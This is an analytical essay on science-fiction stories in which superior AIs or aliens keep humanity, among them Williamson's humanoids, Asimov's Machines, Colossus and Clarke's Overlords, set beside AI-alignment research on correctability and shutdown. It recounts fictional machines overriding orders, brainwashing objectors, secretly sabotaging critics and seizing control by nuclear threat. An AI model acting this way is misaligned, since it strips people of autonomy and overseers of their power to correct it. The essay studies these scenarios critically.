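# Caretaker and zoo scenarios in science fiction as models of how a superior AI or alien power might treat humanity

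## How stories of being kept serve as models of a superior power

Caretaker and zoo scenarios are stories and arguments in which an alien species or artificial intelligence far more capable than humanity keeps people alive under its control instead of destroying them. The idea is older than the computer, and science fiction writers have worked it out in great detail. Philosophers and AI researchers borrow from these stories, partly because humans have never lived under a mind much stronger than their own, which leaves no real case to study. Many of the scenarios start from how people treat animals, since humans have long been the stronger party in that relationship.

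### Two early statements

H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898) is mostly about slaughter, as Martians land in southern England and defeat the British army in a couple of weeks. In a late chapter, *The Man on Putney Hill*, the narrator meets an artilleryman who has thought about what comes after the defeat. He says there never was a war, "any more than there's war between man and ants". Ants build cities and have revolutions until men want them out of the way and remove them. But the Martians also eat people. The artilleryman expects that once they have destroyed the guns and railways, they will start catching humans systematically, keeping the best in cages and breeding them. He thinks they will make pets of some and teach them tricks, and may train others to hunt the humans still at large. The narrator protests that no human being would hunt other humans, and the artilleryman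 replies that plenty would do it cheerfully.

The artilleryman in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* expects many of the captives to be content. He says the Martians will be "just a godsend" to the clerks of the London suburbs, who spend their lives afraid of losing their jobs and will now have roomy cages, fattening food and no worry. He predicts that in a few generations the tame humans will be big, beautiful and stupid. He plans to live in the drains with a chosen group, steal nothing, and pass for "harmless vermin" until humans have learned enough to capture the Martians' machines.

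Wells gives the reader reasons to doubt this man. His free band would have no room for the weak, who "ought to die". The narrator is completely won over at first, but begins to lose faith when he sees that a week's work on the escape tunnel has produced a burrow of barely ten yards, which the narrator could have dug in a day. Bacteria kill the Martians before anyone in the novel can test the forecast.

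The best-known statement about machines keeping humans appeared in *Life* magazine. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) describes a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and draws on an interview with Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research. According to Darrach, Minsky said that once computers got control, humans might never get it back and would survive only if the computers allowed it: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The article describes planners who gradually hand the economy over to computers, and a Defense Department that gives up human direction of strategy for the sake of speed. It also reports Minsky's objections to pulling the plug, which were that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defence would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and that the Russians were only about three years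 behind. In this scenario, computers gain power because people delegate it, and rivalry between states makes it hard to take back.

It is uncertain whether Minsky made the remark about pets. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, found many reasons to distrust the article. The historian Pamela McCorduck reported that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations attributed to him. In a later interview, Minsky called the article's most famous line, a forecast of human-level machine intelligence within three to eight years, "made up", and other accounts also say he denied it. Bert Raphael, who helped lead the robot project, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". None of the denials Muehlhauser collected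 is specifically about the remark on pets, and he was still looking for a copy of the rebuttal. The remark is best treated as attributed to Minsky, who may have disowned it along with the rest.

Even if Minsky did make the remark, he may have meant it as a provocation. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, a profile based on a 1993 visit, Horgan (2026) recalls that a former associate of Minsky's begged him not to exploit Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and not to use anything Minsky hadn't said three times. Despite the doubts about its origin, the remark has become a starting point for arguments about freedom, since even a well-treated pet lives at its owner's discretion.

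### The basic terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described something similar, which he called an ultraintelligent machine. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *Should we be afraid of AI?* quotes the passage in which Good called this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

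An AI is *aligned* if it has the goals its makers or humanity would want it to have, and *misaligned* if it lacks them. *Power asymmetry* is a gap in capability so large that the weaker side cannot resist, bargain with or punish the stronger. Even a perfectly kind superintelligence would have this advantage over everyone it was kind to.

The *keeper* is the superior power in any of these scenarios, whether machine or alien. In a *caretaker scenario*, the keeper runs human affairs for what it believes is the good of humans. It often practises *paternalism*, overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. In a *zoo scenario*, the keeper keeps humans alive for its own purposes, either confining them or only watching them. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* includes both confinement and watching, and opens with Martians studying humanity as a man with a microscope studies the creatures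 in a drop of water.

Caretaker and zoo scenarios differ in the keeper's purpose, but a keeper can have more than one. An owner may love a pet and still keep it for the owner's pleasure. A keeper may also sincerely believe that it serves humans while serving something else. Some settings are hard to classify. In Iain M. Banks's Culture, a society run by benevolent machines, the people could be seen as either citizens or pets.

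### Stories as thought experiments

A novelist who writes about a keeper has to decide early what the keeper wants and what it can do. The novelist then uses the plot to work out how people would live under such a power. De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, find the same procedure in everyday counterfactual thinking, in which a person lays out a series of causes, changes one and works out what would follow. Philosophers also do this in thought experiments, but in a few lines and with almost no context.

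De Smedt and De Cruz argue that when people imagine distant events, they tend to keep the essential features and drop the circumstances, and so overestimate how good the good outcomes would be and how bad the bad ones would be. Fiction puts the circumstances back. A benevolent machine that looks after everyone is easy to approve of in the abstract, but harder once an author has to show what it does when somebody asks it to stop.

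One of their comparisons comes close to the subject of keepers. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used probabilities to argue that people may well be living in a computer simulation, unless civilisations never run any. Daniel Galouye had imagined such a world in his novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), where the simulated people are conscious, do not know they are simulated, and were created by a sadist. Galouye could hardly avoid the question of what a creator owes to the creatures, which Bostrom's paper does not address.

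In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, the behavioural scientists Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose turning the "elaborate thought experiments" of science fiction into laboratory experiments, by placing volunteers in simulated futures and measuring what they do. They want to address the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, in which a society can steer a technology most easily while the technology is new, but also knows least about its effects then. By the time the effects are clear, habits and institutions have become hard to change. A keeper would be the extreme case, because after a certain point nobody could steer it at all.

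The method can address parts of the problem. Rahwan and colleagues review, among other studies, work on machines as managers in which people obeyed a robot boss. But volunteers can leave a laboratory at any time, which people under a keeper may not be able to do. Argument and stories are the only guides to the whole situation.

The stories differ in many details, but we can compare them by asking the same four questions about each. The answers already differ between the two early statements.

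- What reason has the keeper to keep people? The artilleryman's Martians want food, and perhaps company and hunting dogs. Minsky's computers have no stated reason, and the word "lucky" covers the gap.
- Who sets the terms, and can people contest them? The Martians set them alone. The computers inherit their powers from human officials, so in Darrach's account there is a period beforehand in which people could still set conditions, and Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert wanted the problem of control solved within it.
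- Can people leave? *Exit* means the ability of the kept to leave the arrangement and live on their own terms. The artilleryman counts on a poor sort of exit, underground and on sufferance. For a country that depends on its computers there is none that it could survive.
- What would end the arrangement? The artilleryman hopes for captured fighting machines. Minsky's version has no ending.

The first question matters most for whether anyone survives, and the other three matter most for what survival would be worth. A story may answer one of them well and have nothing to offer on another. The artilleryman says a lot about motives and the psychology of captives, but very little about how a few men hiding in a drain could overcome a power that had just defeated an empire.

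### Why fiction misleads as evidence

A thought experiment can show what follows from its assumptions but not that they hold, and readers easily forget the difference. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, described people who answer an argument about AI with a film. He observed that they treat the film as an illustrative case to learn from, as if it had happened on another planet much like Earth. They don't believe it is true, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* series. Yudkowsky noticed that he had done the same thing when he defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel against the charge of not being very clever by saying that the man had lost most of his hardware.

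Yudkowsky also gives a more technical reason. He says that opening a discussion by asking whether AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, jumps to a 100-bit proposition without the 98 bits of evidence needed to locate it. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so 100 bits single out one future among roughly 10^30, and 98 bits narrow the field to four. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that nearly all the evidence is needed to find the few possibilities that deserve a yes-or-no question. A film presents one possibility without that evidence. An author also has to choose specific details, such as which weapon the hero holds, and cannot spread a plot over a probability distribution.

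Writers also choose scenarios that make good stories. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that humankind suddenly going extinct without warning may be much more probable than heroes beating back an army of robots, but nobody makes films about it because it would be no fun to watch. Bostrom calls the resulting error good-story bias.

The needs of the plot bias stories about being kept. Such a story requires living people, so the author must give the superior power a reason to spare them. The number of keepers in fiction is therefore no guide to how often a real superior power would keep anybody. Readers also need an antagonist they can understand, so fictional keepers tend to have motives that can be explained in a speech, which a real superintelligence may not have. The characters need a conflict they can affect, so authors give them a flaw to exploit or an argument to win, where a true asymmetry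 of power would leave them neither. Wells gave his characters less influence than most authors do. In *The War of the Worlds*, humans achieve almost nothing against the Martians, who die of bacterial infection.

Even a modest claim such as "if the keeper is like this, life will be like that" needs checking, because the writer chose the consequences as well as the premises. Another writer could imagine people living more happily under the same machine. Vivid writing makes such claims harder to check. De Smedt and De Cruz cite an experiment in which readers picked up invented facts from a story and then insisted they had known them before reading it.

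Fiction can influence institutions too. Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which oblige his fictional robots to protect and obey people, appeared in a 100-page report by the US Navy. Kanta Dihal, who researches stories about AI, called this "slightly terrifying" in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, pointing out that the Laws are "a storytelling device".

### What the stories are evidence of

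Stories are good evidence about the people who tell them. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works that imagine AI, and sorts the findings into four hopes, each paired with a fear.

| Hope | Paired fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
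| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against its makers |

Control links the hope and the fear in each pair. Stories about keepers are interesting partly because they fit this scheme awkwardly. People under a caretaker have lost control, which belongs with the fear of an uprising, yet they may receive all the ease and gratification they hoped for. In The War of the Worlds, the clerks whom the artilleryman expects the Martians to cage would have both ease and obsolescence.

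A survey of 300 works shows what people imagine but is not evidence of what will happen. Cave and Dihal claim, however, that such perceptions can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate the technology, even when the perceptions are quite detached from it.

The debate of 2026 supports them to some degree. In the October column *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Finn (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, invoked the film *Her* when he introduced a new model, and that researchers joke nervously about building Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, suspects that the industry has misread its dystopias, since it seems to treat some of them as goals.

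He also describes a more direct route. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, including stories about AI, and the models readily change their manner to suit a role that a user sets up for them. Anthropic has also trained some models on purpose-made stories in which AI assistants give sound advice in ethically ambiguous situations. Finn concludes that stories about what AI might be shape what AI becomes. His examples support a weaker claim, that stories can steer a model's behaviour and that at least one developer thinks the effect is strong enough to use. They don't show whether training a model on many stories about benevolent keepers would make it more inclined to become one.

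## Machines ordered to protect people: Williamson's humanoids and Asimov's Machines

Wells's Martians keep people for the Martians' own benefit. Soon after the Second World War, the American science fiction writers Jack Williamson and Isaac Asimov wrote instead about machines whose makers had ordered them to keep people from harm. In both stories, the machines take control of human affairs because they follow that order faithfully. They are neither malicious nor malfunctioning, which is why these two stories are the standard cases of a caretaker scenario.

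### The Prime Directive

Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction* under the tagline "To serve and obey mankind was good; to protect was to destroy!" The main character, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a new shop staffed by small, graceful black robots called humanoids. Their motto, which they call the Prime Directive, is "To serve and obey, and guard men from harm." One great brain on the distant planet Wing IV controls them all.

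In Williamson's "With Folded Hands", Underhill's wife, Aurora, takes in a sick old lodger named Sledge, who turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. Sledge explains that his research in physics led to weapons that killed almost everyone on Wing IV. He lost his faith in people and built machines to save them from themselves. He expected the danger to come from politicians and soldiers who would want robots for their wars, so he designed the central brain to protect its directive from all human interference, including his own.

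### How guarding displaces obeying

The humanoids begin with a free trial. Underhill orders the one in his kitchen to leave, but it refuses, saying that Aurora accepted the trial and only she can end it. At this stage it still obeys a person. Another humanoid asks him to sign over his property in exchange for the humanoids' service. When he replies that he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, it tells him that this is impossible under the Prime Directive, because men no longer need to care for themselves.

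Underhill's refusal makes little difference. Customers return their androids, and a salesman quits because his humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. Humanoids soon staff the bank that calls in Underhill's loans, and they assist the judges and lawyers in the case that leads to his eviction. They have outcompeted every person and institution he could have turned to, without yet using force against him.

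The humanoids then ban everyday activities and possessions they consider dangerous. After Underhill drives through a red light, a humanoid explains that driving is much too dangerous for humans and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. The humanoids rebuild his house with doors, windows and taps that he cannot work. They stop Aurora cooking because stoves are hot and knives are sharp, and they take away her needles, her novels (which deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations) and her sweets, since even slight overweight shortens life. The couple's son loses his football, skates and pocketknife. When Underhill sarcastically suggests wooden blocks as a safe toy, the humanoid warns him about splinters and offers plastic ones. Aurora had welcomed the trial, but she ends up in tears. When she asks whether they can ever get rid of the humanoids, one standing beside her answers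 that its function is to serve all men forever.

The humanoids still obey some orders, and they will fetch a doctor if Underhill asks for one. But they obey only when they see no risk, and they can see some risk in almost anything. The directive lists serving and obeying first but has no rule for orders that conflict with safety, and in practice the humanoids always choose safety.

The bans cause only some of the harm. Underhill's daughter, Gay, wants to be a great musician, and the humanoids are willing to teach her the violin, but she gives it up because she could never play as well as they do. Sledge saw the same thing on Wing IV, where scholars stopped working because the humanoids could answer any question. A directive that respected liberty would let Aurora have her needles back without giving Gay a reason to practise. Gay's loss comes from living beside a far more capable agent, and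 would probably occur even if that agent were much gentler.

### The failed attack and the surgery

Sledge tried to amend the directive long before he met Underhill. A man had broken into his office on Wing IV to kill him and set people free. The humanoids overpowered the intruder and operated on his brain, and when Sledge next saw him, he was smiling and said he liked the humanoids. Sledge then toured the planet to find out why anyone would hate him. What he saw persuaded him to rewrite the directive so that people could risk their lives if they chose, but the humanoids would not let him near the machinery.

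When Sledge built the humanoids, he ordered them not to touch him, enter a place where he was, or interfere with his freedom unless he asked. They ignored this exemption, forced him onto a ship and exiled him. In Two Rivers he and Underhill secretly build a weapon meant to destroy the central brain by setting off nuclear fusion in the seas of Wing IV. The two men switch it on, but the humanoids across the alley keep building. One of the humanoids breaks the lock and explains that the brain now has a shield, based on what they learned from the man who tried to kill Sledge. They had known about the project and let Sledge finish because they wanted fusion power for themselves.

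Sledge collapses, and the humanoid does not help. The danger to the directive has passed, so his exemption applies again and the humanoid may neither aid nor hinder him. The humanoids treat him only when he gives up the exemption. This is odd in a story about excessive protection, since they would have let a man die because he had once asked them to leave him alone. The exemption overrides their duty to protect Sledge from himself, and gives way only when he threatens the directive. For decades it has let him skip meals and work himself sick. If he had written the same exemption for everyone, most of the misery in Two Rivers would never have happened, though people still could not have changed the system.

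The next day Sledge is cheerful, with bandages around his head. He does not remember building the humanoids and thinks whoever built them made something wonderful. A humanoid says it has removed a benign tumour that gave him hallucinations, including an irrational belief that he disliked the Prime Directive. Underhill knows this is a lie. On the drive home, his humanoid asks whether he is unwell. Terrified, he says he is perfectly happy and does not need an operation.

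The humanoids treat an objection as a symptom, and after the surgery the patient approves of them, so the last evidence that anything is wrong is gone. A survey of Two Rivers a year later would probably find nearly everybody satisfied. Contentment is normally some evidence of how well a government or a parent is doing, but it is no evidence about a keeper that can produce contentment directly.

### The origin of the story and its sequel

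In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson said he wrote his humanoids story just after the war, when the atomic bomb had made people fear that well-intentioned inventions might end in disaster. He had also abandoned a story about an astronaut whose robot companion could survive heat, radiation and high gravity that would kill a man. Looking at that fragment, he was struck by how inferior people are to machines in many ways. He wrote down as his theme that the perfect machine would prove perfectly destructive.

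Much later, Williamson noticed a more personal source. He spent his first three years on an isolated ranch in the mountains of Sonora, Mexico, where his mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers. His father built a crib, and she apparently kept him in it too long. Williamson told McCaffery that he felt trapped by people he could not hate because he loved them, and that he came to deeply distrust "benevolent protection". He also acknowledged that the floor was mud and that scorpions crawled on it. His mother was right about the danger, as the humanoids are right that knives cut people, and this makes their paternalism harder to argue against.

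The sequel, *The Humanoids*, began as a magazine serial in 1948 and came out as a book in 1949. A physicist named Forester joins a band of rebels with psychic powers, an idea from the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell. The humanoids defeat the rebels and alter Forester's mind, and he wakes thirty years later with no wish to resist. The inventor, now named Mansfield, defends his creation, and people are preparing to settle another galaxy under the humanoids' care.

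Kirkus Reviews, reviewing a later edition of *The Humanoids*, found that the novel "puts a more hopeful complexion on matters". But Williamson told McCaffery that he meant the ending to be tragic, told from the viewpoint of people brainwashed into thinking they were happy. He saw reviews from about fifty newspapers, and no two reviewers read the ending the same way. He considered this a failure, but the confusion follows from the premise. Forester may be happy because he finally understands the humanoids or because they rebuilt him to be happy, and he would describe his life in the same words either way.

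### Asimov's Machines

The Libertarian Futurist Society gave "With Folded Hands" its award for classic fiction in 2018. *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard's appreciation of the story, treats it as an example of how science fiction writers comment on one another's work. Asimov had published his Three Laws of Robotics in 1942, before Williamson's story appeared. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless that conflicts with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. The Laws explicitly rank safety above obedience, as Williamson's humanoids do in practice.

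Asimov's story about machines in charge of the world, "The Evitable Conflict", closes the collection *I, Robot* (1950). In 2052 four giant computers, the Machines, direct the economies of the four Regions of Earth. War, unemployment and famine are over. People follow the Machines' advice voluntarily, because it is good. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, worries about some small errors. World Steel has made 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain has fallen short of its target. Deseret News (2026) opened an article on Asimov and AI with this plot, and described the problem as Byerley first sees it, that machines supposed never to make mistakes have begun to glitch.

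The errors do little damage. In the Eastern Region, waste has risen from about a thousandth of one per cent of production to just under a tenth of one per cent. Byerley is troubled because nobody can check the Machines. Engineers used one artificial brain to design a more complicated one, repeated this ten times, and no longer understand the result. When he asks a Machine about the steel, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

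Byerley notices that the people involved in the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who oppose the Machines. He concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them, and plans to outlaw the Society. Susan Calvin, an elderly expert on robot psychology, tells him he is wrong. A Machine learns from each act of disobedience how far and in what direction an executive tends to depart from its advice. It can then adjust the advice so that the executive's disobedience produces the intended result.

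Calvin argues that the Machines are making the errors on purpose. A plant manager named Vrasayana loses his factory to a more efficient competitor because his Machine did not warn him to modernise. The engineer Villafranca loses his post on the canal after an accident, and insists that the Machine has changed its figures since he followed them. Both men were members of the Society. Neither suffers much, since Vrasayana finds a job in the new factory and Villafranca's employers offer him a lower post, which he refuses. The Machines do only enough harm to keep their opponents out of positions where they could threaten the system.

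The Machines conceal all this to spare people's feelings. Calvin says that learning the Machines control the future might make people unhappy and hurt their pride, and the Machines must not make people unhappy. They may be steering humanity towards a world of cities or back to farming, preferably without telling anyone, since people would resist a change whose benefits they could not see.

Byerley calls this horrible. Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, and says people never controlled their future anyway, since they were always at the mercy of the weather, economic forces and war. But her comparison omits that the Machines, unlike a drought, single out the people who complain about them and arrange for them to lose their jobs. This makes the Machines' power a case of domination, in which people are exposed to another's power to interfere at will.

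Calvin is also more confident than her evidence justifies. She has a pattern of failures, one evasive answer and a lifetime's experience with robots. If she is right, any mistake may be part of a plan too clever for people to follow. But a broken Machine would also make mistakes it could not explain, and anyone who believed her theory would leave it running. Byerley objects that she does not know this, and she replies that people can only keep guessing. Asimov presents her as right, but people living under real machines would not have that assurance.

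### From one human being to humanity

Calvin gets from the First Law to world government by applying the law to humanity as a whole. She says the Machines work for everyone rather than for any particular person, so they must not harm humanity or let it suffer harm they could prevent. Since economic disruption harms humanity, and losing the Machines would cause the worst disruption of all, she concludes that they must protect themselves first and may hurt a few people slightly to do so. Self-preservation comes last in the original Laws, but once humanity depends on the Machines, their survival becomes part of the First Law.

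The Machines came to think this way without being reprogrammed, by generalising an existing rule to fit their job. Asimov made the change explicit in *Robots and Empire* (1985), where two robots, Daneel and Giskard, work out a Zeroth Law that ranks above the other three: a robot may not injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. Giskard uses it to justify letting Earth slowly become radioactive, because he expects this to push people to settle the galaxy. He cannot be sure he is right, and the strain destroys his brain. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel admits that the law is hard to apply, because a robot can judge whether a person has been hurt, but humanity is an abstraction and nobody knows how to measure an injury to it.

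The original First Law makes a robot overprotective, but it also shields each individual. The Zeroth Law lets a robot sacrifice individuals whenever it believes the total will come out better. (Prime Intellect, a fictional machine of the 1990s that also runs on Asimov's laws, takes them in yet another direction.)

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the computer rules openly and makes no effort to spare anyone's pride, whereas the citizens of Asimov's world do not know what governs them. The president of a North American superpower gives a computer named Colossus control of the nuclear arsenal, hoping to make war impossible. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and joins forces with it, and when both governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus then rules the world by nuclear threat and offers peace in return.

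### Why a rule against harm bans every risk

Williamson's outcome depends on three features of the humanoids, and it helps to see what each contributes.

The humanoids' directive requires them to prevent harm as well as to avoid causing it. A robot could avoid hurting people by doing nothing, but one that must guard them is responsible for every accident it could have prevented. The more it can foresee and control, the more accidents that includes. The phrase "through inaction" in Asimov's First Law has the same effect.

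The directive also gives no weight to liberty, so nothing counts against a ban. Suppose a thousand people enjoy six activities, and we can score how much each is worth to them. In the invented figures below, the keeper bans the activities one at a time, starting with the most dangerous.

| Activity banned | Injuries a year | Value to people (points) | Total injuries prevented | Total value lost |
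|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Woodworking | 20 | 40 | 100 | 80 |
| Driving | 12 | 30 | 112 | 110 |
| Cooking | 5 | 25 | 117 | 135 |
| Sewing | 1 | 20 | 118 | 155 |
| Walking in the park | 0.5 | 25 | 118.5 | 180 |

A keeper that tolerates up to 50 injuries a year from any one activity bans only football. If it tolerates 10, it also bans woodworking and driving, and at 3 it bans cooking as well. If it tolerates none, it bans every activity. The first three bans prevent about 95 per cent of the injuries. The last two together prevent one and a half injuries a year and remove 45 points of value, more than the football ban does. A person weighing injuries against value would stop well before the end, but a keeper that considers only injuries has no reason to stop, because every further ban reduces them.

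Suppose the keeper has an exchange rate, *k*, and allows an activity only if it causes fewer than *k* injuries per point of value. With *k* at 1, it bans only football, whose 80 injuries exceed the limit of 40. With *k* at 0.3, it also bans woodworking and driving but still allows cooking, whose 5 injuries are below the limit of 7.5. The humanoids behave as though *k* were zero, so any risk is enough for a ban.

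The example is too simple because the humanoids often make an activity safe instead of banning it, as with the plastic blocks, and they still let people walk in the park while a humanoid watches. A sufficiently capable keeper could therefore leave people with plenty to do, but they could no longer do anything unsupervised, or anything where danger is part of the point, such as mountaineering.

The third feature is the humanoids' power. Human officials sometimes consider only safety when they write rules, but enforcement costs money, people evade the rules, and voters get annoyed. These obstacles usually stop a bad rule long before it bans sewing. The humanoids have unlimited labour, watch everybody and answer to no one. When McCaffery suggested that they could stand for any protection that becomes constricting, even a seat belt, Williamson agreed. But a seat belt law leaves the driver free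 to drive and to campaign against the law. Williamson himself thought that total freedom could be as hazardous as total control, so reading his story as an argument against safety rules in general would be a mistake.

### Would a better directive fix it?

Part of the problem is that Sledge wrote a bad directive. He could have told the humanoids to respect people's choices, or defined harm to include the loss of freedom. His own exemption shows that the humanoids can leave a man alone when their instructions require it, and a sensible value of *k* would have prevented most of Aurora's losses.

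Asimov's story is a useful test of the reply because his Machines already define harm more broadly, counting unhappiness and wounded pride as injuries. This makes them far more pleasant to live under than the humanoids, but it is also why they deceive everyone. Adding freedom to the list could go wrong in a similar way. A machine ordered to prevent people from feeling unfree might hide its control more carefully, or operate on anyone who noticed it.

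*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, gives the worry a more exact form. It models a machine whose objective covers only some of the things a person values, in a world of limited resources. The paper works out the conditions under which continuing to optimise that objective makes the person worse off without limit, because the machine keeps using up whatever the objective leaves out. Sledge's directive left out liberty. The paper also shows that the person can do better if they are able to update the objective over time. By that standard, Sledge's worst mistake was to make the directive impossible to change, since anyone who writes a directive will forget something.

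*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, suggests one way to keep a machine open to correction. A machine that is uncertain what people want can treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is doing something wrong, which gives it a reason to allow the shutdown. The incentive disappears when the machine is certain, or when it thinks people are poor judges of their own interests. The humanoids have both problems. One of them tells Underhill that human beings "lack discrimination of good and evil", and cites his attempt to stop them as proof.

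Developers today train language models on large numbers of examples, often guided by a long document about how the model should behave, rather than building a single directive into an AI's circuits. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic addresses Sledge's two mistakes separately. When a person wants to do something legal that endangers only themselves, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally to favour autonomy, which amounts to setting *k* well above zero. It also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems.

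A document like this is much better than the Prime Directive, but a developer still has to get the model to follow it. Sledge could at least count on the humanoids to do exactly what he had written. Developers who train a model can't count on this, and the model may fully understand what they meant without being disposed to act on it.

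## Alien guardians with their own purpose: Clarke's Overlords and Butler's Oankali

Unlike Williamson's humanoids and Asimov's Machines, aliens who take charge of Earth have their own reasons for doing so, which the people they govern must guess at or take on trust. In *Childhood's End* (1953), by the British writer Arthur C. Clarke, and *Dawn* (1987), by the American writer Octavia Butler, alien guardians bring peace and health to a species that is preparing to destroy itself or has just done so. They also have a use for humans that no human chose. Clarke's Overlords hide it for more than half a century, while Butler's Oankali explain it early on, although humans can refuse only by dying out.

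### A conquest with hardly any force

*Childhood's End* begins during a space race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Enormous ships appear over the world's great cities, and after some days Karellen, the Supervisor for Earth, announces by radio in perfect English that he is taking charge of international affairs. People call his species the Overlords.

In Clarke's *Childhood's End*, one great power fires a nuclear missile at an Overlord ship. The missile vanishes, and Karellen ignores the culprits. South Africa's new government oppresses the white minority. When it refuses to stop, the Overlords block out the sun there for half an hour, and the government gives way the next day. According to the study guide SparkNotes, the Overlords needed no further demonstrations of power. Even their fleet is mostly for show, since the fifty ships over the world's capitals turn out to be projections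 of a single one (Samuelson, 1973).

The Overlords leave human institutions in place and pass their orders through one man, Rikki Stormgren, the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Stanford Law School's *BioSci Fi* (2013) attributes the lack of effective opposition to their overwhelming power and apparent altruism. A few people still object that humans should unite Earth themselves, and some of them kidnap Stormgren. When he challenges them to name one act of the Overlords that has not been beneficial in the end, they cannot.

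Stormgren's challenge is weaker than it sounds, because everything he knows about the Overlords would be equally true whether they were kind rulers or were keeping people in good condition for some later purpose. Bertrand Russell made the same point in 1912 with the example of a chicken that learns to trust the man who feeds it every day and eventually wrings its neck.

### What the Overlords end and what they forbid

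Karellen refuses to show himself for fifty years. When he does, he looks like the Devil, with leathery wings, little horns and a barbed tail. An earlier appearance would probably have caused panic. As one of Stormgren's visitors foresees, the delay also gives people time to forget how to live without their rulers before they can judge them by sight. Stormgren dismisses talk of independence and heritage as "empty words".

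By then ignorance, disease, poverty and fear have almost disappeared. The Overlords end war and ban cruelty to animals, and they enforce the ban at a bullfight by making the whole crowd feel the bull's pain. But they forbid far less than Williamson's humanoids, who take away Aurora's needles. Karellen tells people they may kill one another if they wish, since that is a matter for their own laws.

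They also confine humans to the neighbourhood of the Earth and Moon. Karellen explains that people are not ready for the complexity of space. LitCharts' *Childhood's End* reports that he compares a human in space to a caveman set down in a modern city. "The stars are not for man," he says. People can see why a kind ruler would ban war or bullfighting, but they have only Karellen's word for why star travel is banned, and the real reason comes out much later.

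Ambition fades during the golden age. Clarke's narrator says that when the Overlords abolished war, hunger and disease, they "also abolished adventure". *Clarke's Utopian Vision* suggests that the stagnation may reflect Clarke's own difficulty with utopia. Samuelson blames both the loss of real suffering and people's sense of inferiority to their rulers. The same sense of inferiority makes Gay give up the violin in Williamson's story. Some of Clarke's characters set up an artists' colony called New Athens on an island to recover what they have lost. As Samuelson notes, the Overlords use the colony to watch the most gifted children, so even this attempt at independence serves their purpose.

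### The disclosure

Children in New Athens begin to dream of other planets and to move objects with their minds. The change spreads, and the children stop responding to their parents. Karellen then tells the world that his species serves the Overmind, a vast, bodiless intelligence that grows by absorbing other races. Humans are suitable because they have latent psychic powers. The Overlords lack these powers and can never join the Overmind, so it sends them to look after races that are ready. One of them compares his people to midwives at a difficult birth.

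Karellen moves the children to a continent of their own, and no more are born. Many parents kill themselves, and the people of New Athens destroy their island with a nuclear bomb. Jan Rodricks, who had stowed away on an Overlord ship, comes home to find he is the last man alive, among some three hundred million children with faces "emptier than the faces of the dead". The children wipe out every other living thing on Earth in an instant, and later consume the planet as they leave to join the Overmind.

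Samuelson describes how the Overlords' account of their mission changes. They first say they came to stop humans from destroying themselves. Later they say the Overmind sent them to oversee humanity's transformation, and then they admit to studying it for purposes of their own. The first account is not exactly false, since a species that had destroyed itself would have been no use to the Overmind, but it leaves out why humans were being saved.

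### Would humans have survived without the Overlords?

If everything in Karellen's last speech is true, human scientists were close to discovering psychic powers they could not have controlled, and might have endangered other worlds as well as their own. "Few races, unaided", have got past that danger. In that case, the Overlords took nothing the adults would otherwise have kept, gave them several decades of peace, and got their children safely through. The Overlords could defend their secrecy as a doctor might defend hiding a hopeless diagnosis from a cheerful patient, since people would hardly have enjoyed the golden age if they had known they were the last generation.

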